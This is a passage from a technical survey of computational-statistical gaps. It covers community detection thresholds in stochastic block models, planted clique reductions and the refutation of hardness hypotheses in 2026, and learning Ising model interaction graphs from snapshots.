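The results for three and four groups at high degree are from Mossel and colleagues. For five to ten assortative groups, they cite no earlier proof and prove their own result only for trees. Sohn and Wein (2025), in *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials*, treat the gap as established for any number of groups from five up, citing Abbe and Sandon among others.

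In practice, the width of the gap matters more than its existence. Decelle and colleagues thought that with only a few assortative groups, the hard region was too narrow to appear in realistic situations. In the colouring problem, it widens quickly as the number of groups q grows. With 100 groups, exhaustive search needs an average degree of about 2q ln q ≈ 920, while known fast methods need (q − 1)² = 9,801.

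The gap also becomes wide for assortative groups once there are many of them. Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, let the number of groups grow with n. In this setting, dλ is roughly the number of links a vertex has inside its own group. They proved that recovery is impossible if this number is below 1 and possible by exhaustive search if it is above 14. Fast methods need it to exceed √d, the Kesten–Stigum threshold. That is about 20 links when the average degree d is 400 and 100 links when it is 10,000, while exhaustive search needs at most 14 in both cases.

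Detecting that groups exist is much easier than finding their members. A block model graph contains about d³(1 + (q − 1)λ³)/6 triangles, compared with d³/6 in a purely random graph of the same density. Suppose there are 100 groups and each vertex has five links, about two of them inside its group. The random graph would have about 21 triangles, give or take 5, and the block model graph about 150. Anyone who counted triangles would be almost certain that the network had groups. But dλ² is 0.8, which is below 1, so no known fast method could sort the vertices into them.

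### Evidence that the threshold is a real barrier

Decelle and colleagues expected recovery to take either linear or exponential time, with nothing in between. In planted clique, by contrast, a longer running time lets an algorithm find somewhat smaller cliques. For more than a decade, the main support for their view, apart from the physics, was that nobody had found a better algorithm. Low-degree bounds existed for detection, but detection can be easy where recovery is hard, as the triangle count shows.

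In 2025 Sohn and Wein proved a low-degree bound for recovery that applies right up to the threshold. They asked how well a polynomial in the edges can predict whether two given vertices are in the same group, measured by a correlation between 0 (useless) and 1 (perfect). For polynomials of degree up to D, where D can be as large as a small power of n, the square of this correlation is at most

(C/n) × Σ (dλ²)^t,

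where t runs from 1 to D and C is a constant. The terms correspond to paths of t edges between the two vertices. When a = 7 and b = 3, the terms shrink and their sum never exceeds 4, so in a large graph the correlation is close to zero. When a = 8 and b = 2, they grow by a factor of 1.8 each time, and in a graph of a million vertices the sum overtakes n at t = 23. The bound then rules out nothing, as it should, because polynomials of degree about log n do recover the groups above the threshold. The proof assumes that a and b are both positive, so it doesn't cover the colouring example, although Sohn and Wein think this is only a limitation of their technique.

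Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Low degree conjecture implies sharp computational thresholds in stochastic block model*, reached a stronger conclusion by assuming more. They showed that if a version of the low-degree conjecture holds for the block model and dλ² is at most 0.99, no algorithm with a running time of up to exp(n^0.99) can find a partition whose correlation with the true one is n^(−0.49). A random partition achieves about n^(−0.5), so no such algorithm does appreciably better than random.

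The argument uses a recovery algorithm to build a detection test. One hides some of the edges, runs the algorithm on the rest, and checks whether the groups it returns predict the hidden edges. If the algorithm succeeded at recovery, this test would often flag block model graphs and almost never flag purely random ones, which would contradict the conjecture. Counting triangles doesn't contradict it, because below the threshold, with a fixed number of groups, the triangle counts of the two kinds of graph overlap too much to give such a test.

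The argument depends on the conjecture. Ansh Nagda had already refuted an earlier version with algorithms that exploit rare events, and Ding and colleagues added a condition that seems to avoid this problem. They also apply the conjecture only to the block model, where none of the algebraic counterexamples arise. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* uses a similar reduction for up to about n^(1/8) groups. Chin and colleagues extended the unconditional bound of Sohn and Wein to almost √n groups.

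The same barrier limits estimates of how strongly the groups are connected. In a dense network with n vertices and q groups, an observer may only want to estimate the probability of a link between each pair of vertices. Ignoring constants, Chin and colleagues give the best possible mean squared error as q²/n² + (log q)/n, while known fast methods achieve q/n. With 10,000 vertices and 50 groups, these errors are about 0.0004 and 0.005. They proved that polynomials of degree up to a small power of n can't improve on q/n if q is well below √n.

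### More than √n groups

When there are more than about √n groups, fast algorithms can succeed below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. This discovery by Chin and colleagues was a surprise, and the methods that Decelle and colleagues used give no prediction for this case.

A fairly dense example shows how this is possible. Suppose a million people are divided into 10,000 groups of 100, and each person has about 30 links inside their group and 1,000 outside it. The network is slightly below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, with dλ² = 0.87; reaching it would take 32 links inside the group. But two members of the same group have about 10 contacts in common, while two people from different groups have about one. A program that lists everyone who shares at least eight contacts with a given person would find about 77 of the other 99 members of that person's group, along with about 15 outsiders.

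Common contacts are walks of two steps. In sparser graphs the walks have to be longer, and Chin and colleagues count non-backtracking walks of k steps between two vertices. If s = dλ is the number of links inside the group, about s^k of the walks from a vertex have stayed in its group, and about d^k have gone anywhere at all. The count is informative if the walks inside the group are numerous enough to reach all n/q members before the rest have flooded the whole graph. In other words, s^k has to reach n/q while d^k is still below n. With q = n^χ groups, some length k satisfies both conditions if

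s > d^(1 − χ).

For χ = 1/2 this is the Kesten–Stigum requirement of √d links inside the group, and for larger χ it is weaker. In the example, χ is 2/3 and d is about 1,000, so the new threshold is about 10 links instead of 32, ignoring constants and logarithms. Small groups are easier in this respect because a short walk can cover them, and short walks accumulate less noise.

A single count leaves too many false matches because outsiders vastly outnumber members, so Chin and colleagues divide the graph into pieces and combine the results. This adds a factor of (log d)² to their condition. For χ = 2/3, even if the unknown constant in the theorem is 1, the guarantee improves on the Kesten–Stigum threshold only when the average degree exceeds about 10¹¹. The theorem shows that the old threshold isn't a barrier in principle, but it gives no new guarantee for sparse networks of realistic size.

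*Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities* (Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) provided the matching lower bound. Up to logarithmic factors, polynomials of degree about log n fail below the new threshold in both sparse and denser graphs. The algorithm that reaches the threshold depends on the density. If the probability of a link between groups is about 1/n, long walks are best. If it is about n^(−1/2), counting triangles or two-step paths works, and at n^(−2/5) the right pattern is a clique of four vertices.

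For most densities in between, the pattern is a ring of small clusters in which every vertex is linked to all those in the two neighbouring clusters. Some vertices are also linked to the two being compared. In a sequel, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025), Carpentier and colleagues proved that counting these patterns works. They conclude that the best algorithms in these denser graphs seem unrelated to eigenvectors. When a spectral method fails to find a large number of small groups, another algorithm may still find them.

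### Exact recovery in denser graphs

Labelling every vertex correctly requires a denser graph, because each vertex must have enough edges to determine its community. Early algorithms with this guarantee needed average degrees that grow like a power of n, according to *Belief propagation, robust reconstruction and optimal recovery of block models* (2013). Later work reduced this to order log n, the smallest order at which no vertex is isolated.

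For two equal groups with link probabilities α(log n)/n inside and β(log n)/n between, exact recovery is possible if √α − √β exceeds √2 and impossible if it is smaller. Polynomial-time algorithms work down to this limit, so there is again no gap. With α = 9 and β = 1, for instance, the difference is 2, and a fast algorithm can label every vertex correctly with high probability. A gap seems to appear when the number of groups, q, grows much faster than log n. Chin and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Xu that proves recovery impossible only when dλ² is below about (log n)/q, which is far below 1 in this case, while the efficient algorithm needs dλ² to be at least a constant.

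### Several layers and time-stamped links

Observers often have several networks on the same people, such as messages, payments and shared memberships. If the groups are the same in every layer and the links are independent, L sparse layers together form another block model with probabilities La/n and Lb/n. The Kesten–Stigum condition becomes Ldλ² > 1. Two layers with a = 7 and b = 3 act like one with a = 14 and b = 6, which meets the condition because (a − b)² = 64 exceeds 2(a + b) = 40. A fast method therefore succeeds on the combined layers, although neither layer alone contains usable information about group membership.

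All the results for a single graph, including the gap, carry over to such layers. For example, suppose there are five groups with no links within any group, and each layer has an average degree of 4. Exhaustive search then needs four layers, for a total degree of 16, while known fast methods need five.

Real groups differ somewhat from layer to layer. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* describes a model in which every vertex has an underlying group, and its group in each layer is a noisy copy of that one. The copy is correct with probability (1 + (q − 1)ρ)/q, so ρ = 1 means that the layers agree completely and ρ = 0 that they are unrelated. A vertex's groups in two different layers then have correlation ρ², and the stability argument for belief propagation, which uses squared correlations, suggests the condition

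dλ² × (1 + (L − 1)ρ⁴) > 1.

With a = 7, b = 3 and two layers, this requires ρ to be above 0.71, so each layer must match the underlying groups for at least 85% of the vertices. Because ρ is raised to the fourth power, extra layers quickly become less useful as they become less alike. This calculation is a heuristic of the kind Decelle and colleagues used, not a theorem. The paper gives conditional low-degree evidence for a conjectured computational threshold in this model.

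Time stamps allow a similar calculation. Suppose the observer has a long series of snapshots with fresh links in each. From one snapshot to the next, a vertex stays in its group with probability η and otherwise picks a group at random. Its groups s snapshots apart have correlation η^s. Adding up the squares over earlier and later snapshots gives the condition

dλ² × (1 + η²)/(1 − η²) > 1.

For a = 7 and b = 3, any η above 1/3 is enough, so a fast method could detect the groups even when people switch between them often. But the links must be drawn anew in each snapshot. Downloading the same list of friendships every week adds no information after the first copy.

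## Reductions, other lower bounds, and hardness assumptions that have fallen

A low-degree bound treats each problem separately, whereas a reduction from planted clique quickly converts its instances into instances of another problem, so a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve planted clique. This argument does not rely on a conjecture about polynomials.

### Getting the randomness right

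A reduction between worst-case problems only has to preserve the answer. It may produce unusual graphs, because a worst-case algorithm has to handle every graph. An average-case algorithm may fail on unusual inputs, so a reduction from planted clique to another average-case problem must turn G(n, 1/2) into the new problem's null model and the planted clique model into its planted model. It also has to apply the same procedure to both kinds of graph, since nobody knows in advance which kind the input is or where the clique lies.

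The planted dense subgraph problem is a simple example. One picks k of n vertices at random, joins each pair of them with probability p, and joins every other pair with a smaller probability q. The planted clique problem is the case p = 1 and q = 1/2.

Keeping each edge of a planted clique graph independently with probability 0.2 gives a planted dense subgraph instance with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. Two clique members always had an edge, so they now have one with probability 0.2. Any other pair had an edge with probability 1/2, so it now has one with probability 0.1. These events are independent, so the result follows the planted dense subgraph model exactly. The same procedure turns G(n, 1/2) into G(n, 0.1). For other densities with p at most 2q, the reduction keeps each edge with probability p and adds each missing one with probability 2q − p.

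A fast test for dense subgraphs of n^0.4 vertices at these densities could also detect planted cliques of n^0.4 vertices, with the same error rates, if we thinned the edges before running it. So if the planted clique conjecture is true, no such test exists.

Many statistical problems involve real numbers instead of edges, and then the match is only approximate. Suppose the target is a table of standard Gaussian noise in which pairs within a hidden group have mean μ. The reduction replaces each edge by a Gaussian number with mean μ. It has to replace each missing edge by a number from whatever distribution makes an even mixture of the two standard Gaussian. If φ is the standard Gaussian density, that distribution has density

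2φ(x) − φ(x − μ).

This function is negative when x is above (ln 2)/μ + μ/2, so it isn't a true density. For μ = 0.1 it is negative only above about x = 7, which standard Gaussian samples almost never reach. Cutting off the negative part causes a total error of less than 1 in 10,000 over all 50 million pairs in a graph of 10,000 vertices. For μ = 1 the function is negative above about x = 1.2, and the reduction fails. The reduction therefore works only if it turns the clique into a faint signal, and much of the work in this area aims at losing less of the signal.

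In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet used planted clique to derive a gap for sparse principal component analysis, which picks out the few variables behind most of the variation in a data set. Other reductions from planted clique lead to submatrix detection, robust estimation of sparse averages and approximate Nash equilibria in games. *Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (2026) adds the problem of estimating how many holes a high-dimensional shape has. A fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the support for all of these results.

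### How the barrier depends on link density

The thinning reduction shows that dense subgraphs are at least as hard to find as cliques of the same size. They seem to be harder, because each pair of vertices carries less evidence. Suppose a graph has a million vertices, q = 1/2 and a hidden group of 2,000. Exhaustive search works only if the group's density exceeds 1/2 by roughly √(ln(n/k)/k), a density of about 0.56. The leading eigenvector reveals the group only when the excess is above √n/(2k), a density of 0.75. Large groups are easier to detect than to recover, because counting all the edges is enough for detection once the excess is around n/k². Up to logarithmic factors, the detection gap closes when k exceeds n^(2/3), or 10,000 vertices here, while the recovery gap remains.

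In sparser networks, the barrier can move in either direction. Suppose first that two members of the group are always twice as likely to be linked as any other pair, however rare links are. The group then adds about k²q/2 edges, while the total number of edges fluctuates by about n√(q/2), so counting edges can detect the group when k is larger than roughly √n/q^(1/4). With a million vertices and an average of 1,000 links each, q is 0.001 and the threshold is about 5,600 vertices, well above √n = 1,000.

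Hajek, Wu and Xu showed that this is a real barrier for fast tests if the planted clique conjecture holds at every fixed background density. Their reduction replaces each vertex with ℓ copies and each pair of vertices with a block of ℓ² pairs, then chooses the number of edges in each block so that the new graph has nearly the right distribution under both models. The graph grows from n to N = ℓn vertices and the group from k to K = ℓk, so a clique of about √n vertices becomes a group of about √(ℓN). The approximation holds while a block contains fewer than about one edge on average, which allows ℓ to be as large as 1/√q. This gives K ≈ √N/q^(1/4), the size at which counting edges starts to work.

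Now suppose the group is dense in absolute terms. In the same network of a million vertices, about 42,000 sets of four vertices are fully linked by chance, but the expected number of fully linked sets of five (5-cliques) is only 0.008. A group of 100 vertices with 20% of its pairs linked contains about eight 5-cliques. Listing every 5-clique is feasible and will usually expose the group, even though its size is only a tenth of √n. Counting each vertex's links would not expose it, because each member has only 20 links inside the group, and the number of links per vertex ordinarily varies by about 32.

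In general, whether this works depends on the exponents a and b in q = n^(−a) and p = k^(−b). A pattern with v vertices and e edges has about n^(v − ae) copies in the background and k^(v − be) in the group. If b is smaller than a, some pattern of fixed size has e/v between 1/a and 1/b. This pattern is common in the group and almost certainly absent elsewhere, and searching for it takes polynomial time because its size is fixed. If b is larger than a and the group is smaller than √n, no polynomial-time method is known.

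When half of all pairs are linked, as in the standard planted clique problem, every pattern of fixed size is common in the background, so this method does not work. The √n barrier applies to such dense graphs. Most social and communication networks are sparse, so √n can be a poor estimate of how large a group must be for a fast program to find it.

### Eleven versions of one conjecture

The planted clique conjecture has many forms, which differ in whether the task is detection or recovery and in how often an algorithm must succeed. Hirahara and Shimizu proved in 2024 that eleven of these forms are equivalent. For example, if a fast algorithm recovers cliques of size n^(1/2 − α) with probability only 1/poly(n), then another fast algorithm recovers cliques of size n^(1/2 − α′), for some other positive α′, with a failure probability exponentially small in a power of n.

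One of the two main steps embeds the n-vertex graph in a larger one. It adds vertices until there are N, decides whether to connect each new pair by a coin flip, and shuffles the labels. The result is exactly a planted clique graph on N vertices with the same k. The step then runs the unreliable algorithm on this graph, checks whether the answer is a clique, and if not, repeats with fresh coin flips. Each repetition surrounds the clique with different random edges, so the algorithm gets many more chances on a graph where it first failed. According to the bound Shimizu gives, raising the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 3 requires N to be about 60 times n. This makes k about eight times smaller relative to the square root of the graph's size, but for large n it hardly changes the exponent when k is written as a power of the number of vertices.

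The other step shrinks the graph by keeping a random subset of the vertices. A purely random graph stays purely random, but in a planted graph the number of clique vertices that survive varies, so the output has a clique of random size. Hirahara and Shimizu could not prove that the models with random and fixed clique sizes are equally hard, so their results for detecting cliques of fixed size are weaker.

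In the random-size model, they determined almost exactly how well a fast test can do. A test's advantage is the probability that it reports a clique when there is one, minus the probability that it reports a clique when there is none. Counting edges has an advantage of order k²/n, which is well under 1% for a clique of 100 vertices among a million. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no fast test can increase this advantage by a factor of n^ε for any constant ε > 0.

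An earlier version of the conjecture, that no fast test could achieve an advantage of even 1/n, was false because counting edges achieves that advantage. This invalidated the proof of a published result that depended on that version. Hirahara and Shimizu showed how to repair the proof with a weaker assumption.

One of the eleven forms is a worst-case claim that no fast algorithm finds large cliques in every almost incompressible graph. A graph is almost incompressible if no computer program much shorter than the graph's own description could print it. If randomised algorithms can't solve NP problems quickly, NP-hardness already rules out a fast algorithm that finds large cliques in all graphs. The two claims differ only in the promise that the graph has no regularities to exploit.

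The equivalence also means that failed attempts to solve any version are evidence that all of them are hard. It does not cover cliques just below √n, such as √n/log n, because every version concerns sizes smaller than √n by a factor of a fixed power of n.

### Local search, statistical queries and sum-of-squares

In 1992 Jerrum gave the first evidence that small planted cliques are hard to find. He studied the Metropolis process, a Markov chain that moves among the cliques of a graph. At each step it picks a random vertex. If the vertex is already in the current clique, the process removes it with a probability set by a temperature parameter. Otherwise, it adds the vertex if the result is still a clique. Jerrum proved that for planted cliques of size k = n^β with β < 1/2, there is a starting clique from which the process needs more than polynomial time to find the planted one.

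For thirty years people read this as support for a barrier at √n. But in 2023 Chen, Mossel and Zadik proved that the process fails for every β below 1, and that over a wide range of temperatures it fails even from the empty clique, the natural starting point. Sorting vertices by their number of edges finds all cliques with β above 1/2, so the process also fails on easy problems. Its failure below √n is therefore very weak evidence that finding cliques of that size is hard.

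Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class of methods that use only approximate averages over many samples. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues proved a lower bound for these algorithms on a two-sided version of planted clique, in which each sample lists one vertex's links to n vertices on the other side. For cliques of size n^(1/2 − δ), with any fixed δ > 0, the algorithms need more than polynomially many queries if the answers are only as precise as n samples allow.

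The sum-of-squares bound applies to the ordinary problem and to a stronger family of algorithms, but Kunisky and Mao point out that it falls slightly short of √n. For a fixed degree d, the known limit of n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) covers every size n^(1/2 − ε). But it is smaller than √n by a factor that grows faster than any power of log n, so sizes such as √n/log n remain open. The bound is also very weak at realistic sizes. If c were 1 and the logarithm natural, the degree-6 limit would be less than one vertex for any graph with fewer than about 26 billion vertices.

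Sum-of-squares bounds are also limited because they concern refutation, which means certifying that a random graph contains no clique of size k. Hirahara and Shimizu show that a fast refutation algorithm would disprove the planted clique conjecture, but nobody has proved the converse, so finding a planted clique could be easy even if certifying its absence is hard. Sum-of-squares bounds can also mislead about refutation itself. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) points to a new refutation algorithm for noisy equations modulo 2 that outperforms the known sum-of-squares bounds.

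### Hardness assumptions refuted in October 2026

A reduction shows that a problem is hard only if the assumption it starts from is true, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted three of the most widely used assumptions in theoretical computer science.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every two points of an n-point network. The standard algorithms take about n² and n³ steps, and two hypotheses stated that no algorithm could lower these exponents. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, found an algorithm that lowers both. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified and strengthened it, reaching n^1.9992 and n^2.9995.

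3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values to n variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of order n log log n/√log n, which is smaller than cn for every c > 0 once n is large enough. Anthropic published its own proof that the hypothesis is false, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A month later Mazor and Pass gave an elementary 18-page proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

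Hundreds of lower bounds depended on these hypotheses. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, calls those based on 3SUM and shortest paths vacuous, although the reductions behind them remain correct. The reductions also helped refute the hypotheses. Researchers had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to a question about triangles in sparse graphs to show that this question was hard, and Claude's algorithm answers a version of it quickly.

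The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also removed the main reason for thinking that finding a clique of size k in an arbitrary graph requires n^Ω(k) steps, though this lower bound may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds survive in a weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990 and remains plausible. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1 − ε)) for any ε > 0.

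### What the refutations mean for planted clique

All three hypotheses made precise claims about worst-case running time, so a tiny improvement was enough to refute them. For a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.02 times n^1.9992, and n would have to be 2^1250 for the ratio to reach two. OpenAI's algorithm is even further from practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the better of its two versions is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text is an exhaustive search below 2^(10^10) variables, and no computer could store an input large enough for either version to do anything else.

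The planted clique conjecture is coarser, because it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Exhaustive search takes n^O(log n) steps, and refuting the conjecture would require a polynomial-time algorithm for some clique size n^(1/2 − α). OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help. Searching for a planted clique involves about (log₂ n)² yes-or-no choices, and even if someone could write the search as a 3-SAT formula with only that many variables, the algorithm's running time would still exceed every polynomial in n.

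Some versions of the conjecture are easier to refute because they also make precise claims about running time. Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm assumed that no algorithm solves the problem in n^o(log n) steps, so an algorithm taking n^√(log n) steps would refute their assumption without refuting the basic conjecture. For their encryption scheme, Ghosal and colleagues assume the problem is hard for algorithms running in n^O((log n)^α) steps, but any positive α suffices, even 0.001. Small changes to the problem can also make a hardness assumption unsafe. Ghosal and colleagues cite an encryption scheme by Hudoba, based on cliques in a modified random graph, that a polynomial-time attack broke.

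In other respects, the case of 3SUM gives some reason to doubt that planted clique is hard. Like planted clique, 3SUM had lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithm, including a proof that decision trees which compare sums of three numbers need about n² comparisons. Those theorems are still true, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which converts the numbers into an unweighted graph and counts triangles by matrix multiplication. Specialists had also tried for decades to find a faster algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas without success. Yet Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, soon found another solution that takes about five pages and uses little more than inclusion and exclusion. Decades of failure by experts now look like weaker evidence of hardness than they did a year ago, including for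 planted clique.

AI has also confirmed a famous hardness conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the proof among OpenAI's results from autumn 2026. The proof shows that, for a certain kind of constraint, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all the constraints can be satisfied at once from systems in which almost none can.

Average-case hardness assumptions are easier to refute than worst-case ones, because an algorithm only has to work on typical inputs. In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gave a slightly faster than exponential algorithm for some versions of learning with errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations from random ones. The algorithm doesn't directly apply to the encryption standard ML-KEM. In November, *Anthropic has found a theoretical way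 to crack advanced encryption* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported an attack that experts think poses no immediate risk and may never be usable.

In October, Bangachev slightly improved on the known methods for noisy parity, where the equations are modulo 2. In this version, each equation involves k of n hidden bits and is wrong with probability n^(−δ). With three bits per equation, 10,000 hidden bits and one wrong equation in about 1,600, the earlier methods need roughly 400,000 equations and the new one needs about 63,000, ignoring constants. Exhaustive search needs about 20,000.

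The new method sets aside about 1,600 of the bits and keeps the equations with exactly two bits outside this set. Each of these equations can be treated as an edge between its two outside bits, so adding up the equations around a cycle cancels all the outside bits. Gaussian elimination then combines the resulting equations until no bits are left. With errors this rare, the right-hand sides of the equations combined this way usually add up to 0, whereas random right-hand sides would do so only half the time. Bangachev used AI to find the link to a 2009 paper by Alon and Feige that contains the main idea.

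None of this lowers the believed barrier of n^(3/2) equations when a constant fraction of them is wrong. For rarer errors, Bangachev argues that theorists cannot reliably predict where the hard region begins, because low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds do not account for methods based on elimination.

As of early December 2026, nobody has announced a proof or refutation of the planted clique conjecture itself. Kunisky and Mao wrote in September that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques much smaller than √n, and Ghosal and colleagues still relied on the conjecture in November. Planted clique appears in none of the titles in Fortnow's list.

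## Learning who affects whom from snapshots of behaviour

In planted clique and community detection, the observer sees every link. But often the links are unknown, and the observer has to infer the interaction graph from independent snapshots, each recording the state of every unit at one moment. A parliament's voting record, for example, shows who voted alike, but not who influenced whom.

### The Ising model and Markov random fields

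The standard model for such data comes from the physics of magnets. Each of n units is in one of two states, written xᵢ = +1 or −1. The Ising model gives a snapshot x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ θ(i, j) xᵢ xⱼ + Σ θ(i) xᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of units, the second runs over single units, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number θ(i, j) is the coupling between i and j, and θ(i) is a bias of unit i towards one state. An edge joins i and j in the interaction graph if their coupling isn't zero. A coupling of 0.5 makes two otherwise isolated, unbiased units agree 73% of the time, and a coupling of 1 makes them agree 88% of the time.

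Santhanam and Wainwright (2009), in *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions*, mention an application to politicians' votes. In this application, a positive coupling between two politicians means that they tend to vote the same way, even after we account for everyone else's votes.

The Ising model is the simplest kind of Markov random field. The general form is

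P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(f(x)),

where f is a polynomial in the states. Its order is the largest number of units multiplied together in any one term, so the Ising model has order 2. Two units are neighbours if some term contains both. Once we know the states of a unit's neighbours, the rest of the network gives no further information about it. In the Ising model, unit u is in state +1 with probability

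1 / (1 + exp(−2(θ(u) + Σ θ(u, i) xᵢ))),

where only the neighbours i contribute to the sum. The coupling is a single number for each pair, so even a perfect reconstruction of the graph doesn't reveal which of two neighbours influences the other.

### Why correlation is a poor guide

Suppose three unbiased units form a chain A–B–C with both couplings equal to 1. A and B have a correlation of tanh 1 ≈ 0.76, as do B and C. A and C have a correlation of 0.76² ≈ 0.58, although no edge joins them. This correlation disappears if we look only at snapshots in which B is +1. Two other units in the same network, joined directly by a weaker coupling of 0.3, have a correlation of only 0.29. Any correlation cut-off low enough to include their edge also adds a false one between A and C.

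The opposite mistake is also possible. If we add a direct coupling of about −0.66 between A and C, it cancels the indirect effect through B, so A and C look independent even though they are neighbours.

The unit most strongly correlated with a given unit may not be its neighbour. Suppose unit U has edges to four others, each of these has an edge to V, and every coupling is 0.5. Then U has a correlation of 0.65 with each of its neighbours and 0.70 with V, because the four indirect paths add up.

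### How many snapshots are necessary

Santhanam and Wainwright proved lower limits that apply to every method, whatever its running time. If λ is the weakest coupling in the graph, one limit on the number of snapshots is

(ln n) / (2λ tanh λ).

With 1,000 units and λ = 0.1, this is about 350 snapshots. With a million units it is about 690, because the count grows with the logarithm of the number of units.

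Strong couplings also make the graph harder to find. If both couplings in the chain A–B–C are 5, all three units agree in all but about one snapshot in 11,000. The chains A–C–B and B–A–C produce almost the same data. When the units disagree, the one that differs is nearly always an end of the chain, so the observer has to wait until each end has differed, which typically takes tens of thousands of snapshots. For larger graphs, Santhanam and Wainwright showed that the number of snapshots needed grows exponentially with the total strength of the couplings at a single unit. If every coupling has some minimum strength, the number needed therefore also grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, d.

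Exhaustive search over graphs provably succeeds with a number of snapshots not too far above these limits, but 1,000 units have about 10^150,000 possible graphs. A smaller search tries every possible set of d neighbours for each unit, which takes time of order n^d or more. For years, nobody knew whether a general method could avoid having d in that exponent.

### Finding pairwise links in about n² steps

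Chow and Liu solved the case of trees in 1968, and later methods handled graphs in which correlations fade quickly with distance. Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014) showed in *Structure learning of antiferromagnetic Ising models* that a graph can be learned even when distant units are strongly correlated, if neighbours can never be active at the same time. In that case, one can start with every possible edge and delete the edge between any two units that are ever active together.

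Bresler (2014), in *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs*, then gave a method for learning any Ising model with a bounded number of neighbours per unit and couplings within fixed limits. The method measures the influence of i on u given a set S of other units. It holds the states of S fixed and compares how often u is +1 when i is +1 with how often u is +1 when i is −1. The influence is the size of this difference, averaged over the states of S. The algorithm for unit u is as follows.

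1. Start with an empty set S.
2. Compute the influence on u, given S, of every unit outside S.
3. If the largest influence exceeds a threshold, add that unit to S and return to step 2.
4. When no influence exceeds the threshold, go through S and remove each unit whose influence, given the rest of S, is below the threshold.

In the example with four intermediaries, the algorithm first adds V, which is not a neighbour of U. Each of U's four neighbours still has influence given V, so the algorithm adds them too. Once all four are in S, V has no influence left, and step 4 removes it.

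The method works because, as Bresler proved for Ising models, whenever S lacks a neighbour of u, at least one missing neighbour has influence above a fixed constant. Couplings can cancel for one neighbour, as they did for A and C, but not for all the missing ones at once. S also can't grow too large, because each added unit removes at least a fixed amount of the uncertainty about u, which starts at no more than one bit.

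The running time is of order n² log n for fixed d, but the constant grows doubly exponentially with d, as does the number of snapshots. Vuffray, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Screening*, reduced this to a single exponential, which is unavoidable. For each unit u, their method chooses numbers t(i) to minimise the average over all snapshots of

exp(−Σ t(i) x_u xᵢ),

plus a penalty that favours setting most of them to zero. If each t(i) equals the true coupling, this factor exactly cancels u's couplings in the formula for P(x). The weighted correlations between u and all other units then vanish, as if u were isolated, and the average is at its minimum. The function is convex, so a program can find this minimum by repeatedly moving downhill. It then discards the couplings that are close to zero.

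Klivans and Meka (2017), in *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights*, predict the state of each unit u by a weighted vote. Each of the other units contributes two candidate predictions, one that u has the same state as that unit and one that u has the opposite state. All candidates start with equal weight. After each snapshot, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor based on how well it predicted u, and the weights of non-neighbours shrink towards zero. Processing a snapshot takes about n² steps for n units. The method doesn't need a limit on the number of neighbours, only on the width, which is the largest total of coupling strengths and bias at any unit.

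Pairwise systems of bounded width in which every unit is visible therefore have no large computational-statistical gap. Fast methods and exhaustive search both need a number of snapshots that is logarithmic in n and exponential in the width. Unlike the algorithms for planted clique, the fast methods work for every graph in the class, not just typical ones.

The constants in these theorems are still very poor. For 1,000 units with three neighbours each and couplings of 0.5, the guarantee of Vuffray and colleagues requires about 10¹³ snapshots for a 95% chance of success, while the lower limit is about 15. Simulations are a better guide to how many snapshots the method needs. *Optimal structure and parameter learning of Ising models* (2016) tests it on many synthetic networks and on data from a D-Wave quantum computer.

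Newer work mostly extends these results. According to *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime* (2025), recent algorithms can learn the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every unit interacts weakly with every other and the width is not bounded. *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing* (2025) shows that, for networks of directed links without loops, an efficient algorithm needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible method. *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025) gives near-optimal guarantees for the more demanding goal of estimating the probabilities of whole snapshots.

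Finding the graph can be easy even when simulating the system is hard. For Ising models with negative couplings, Bresler notes that generating snapshots becomes NP-hard once correlations stop fading with distance, but his algorithm still recovers the graph. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (2026) studies the combined task of learning a model and generating samples from it.

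### When the observer has only averages

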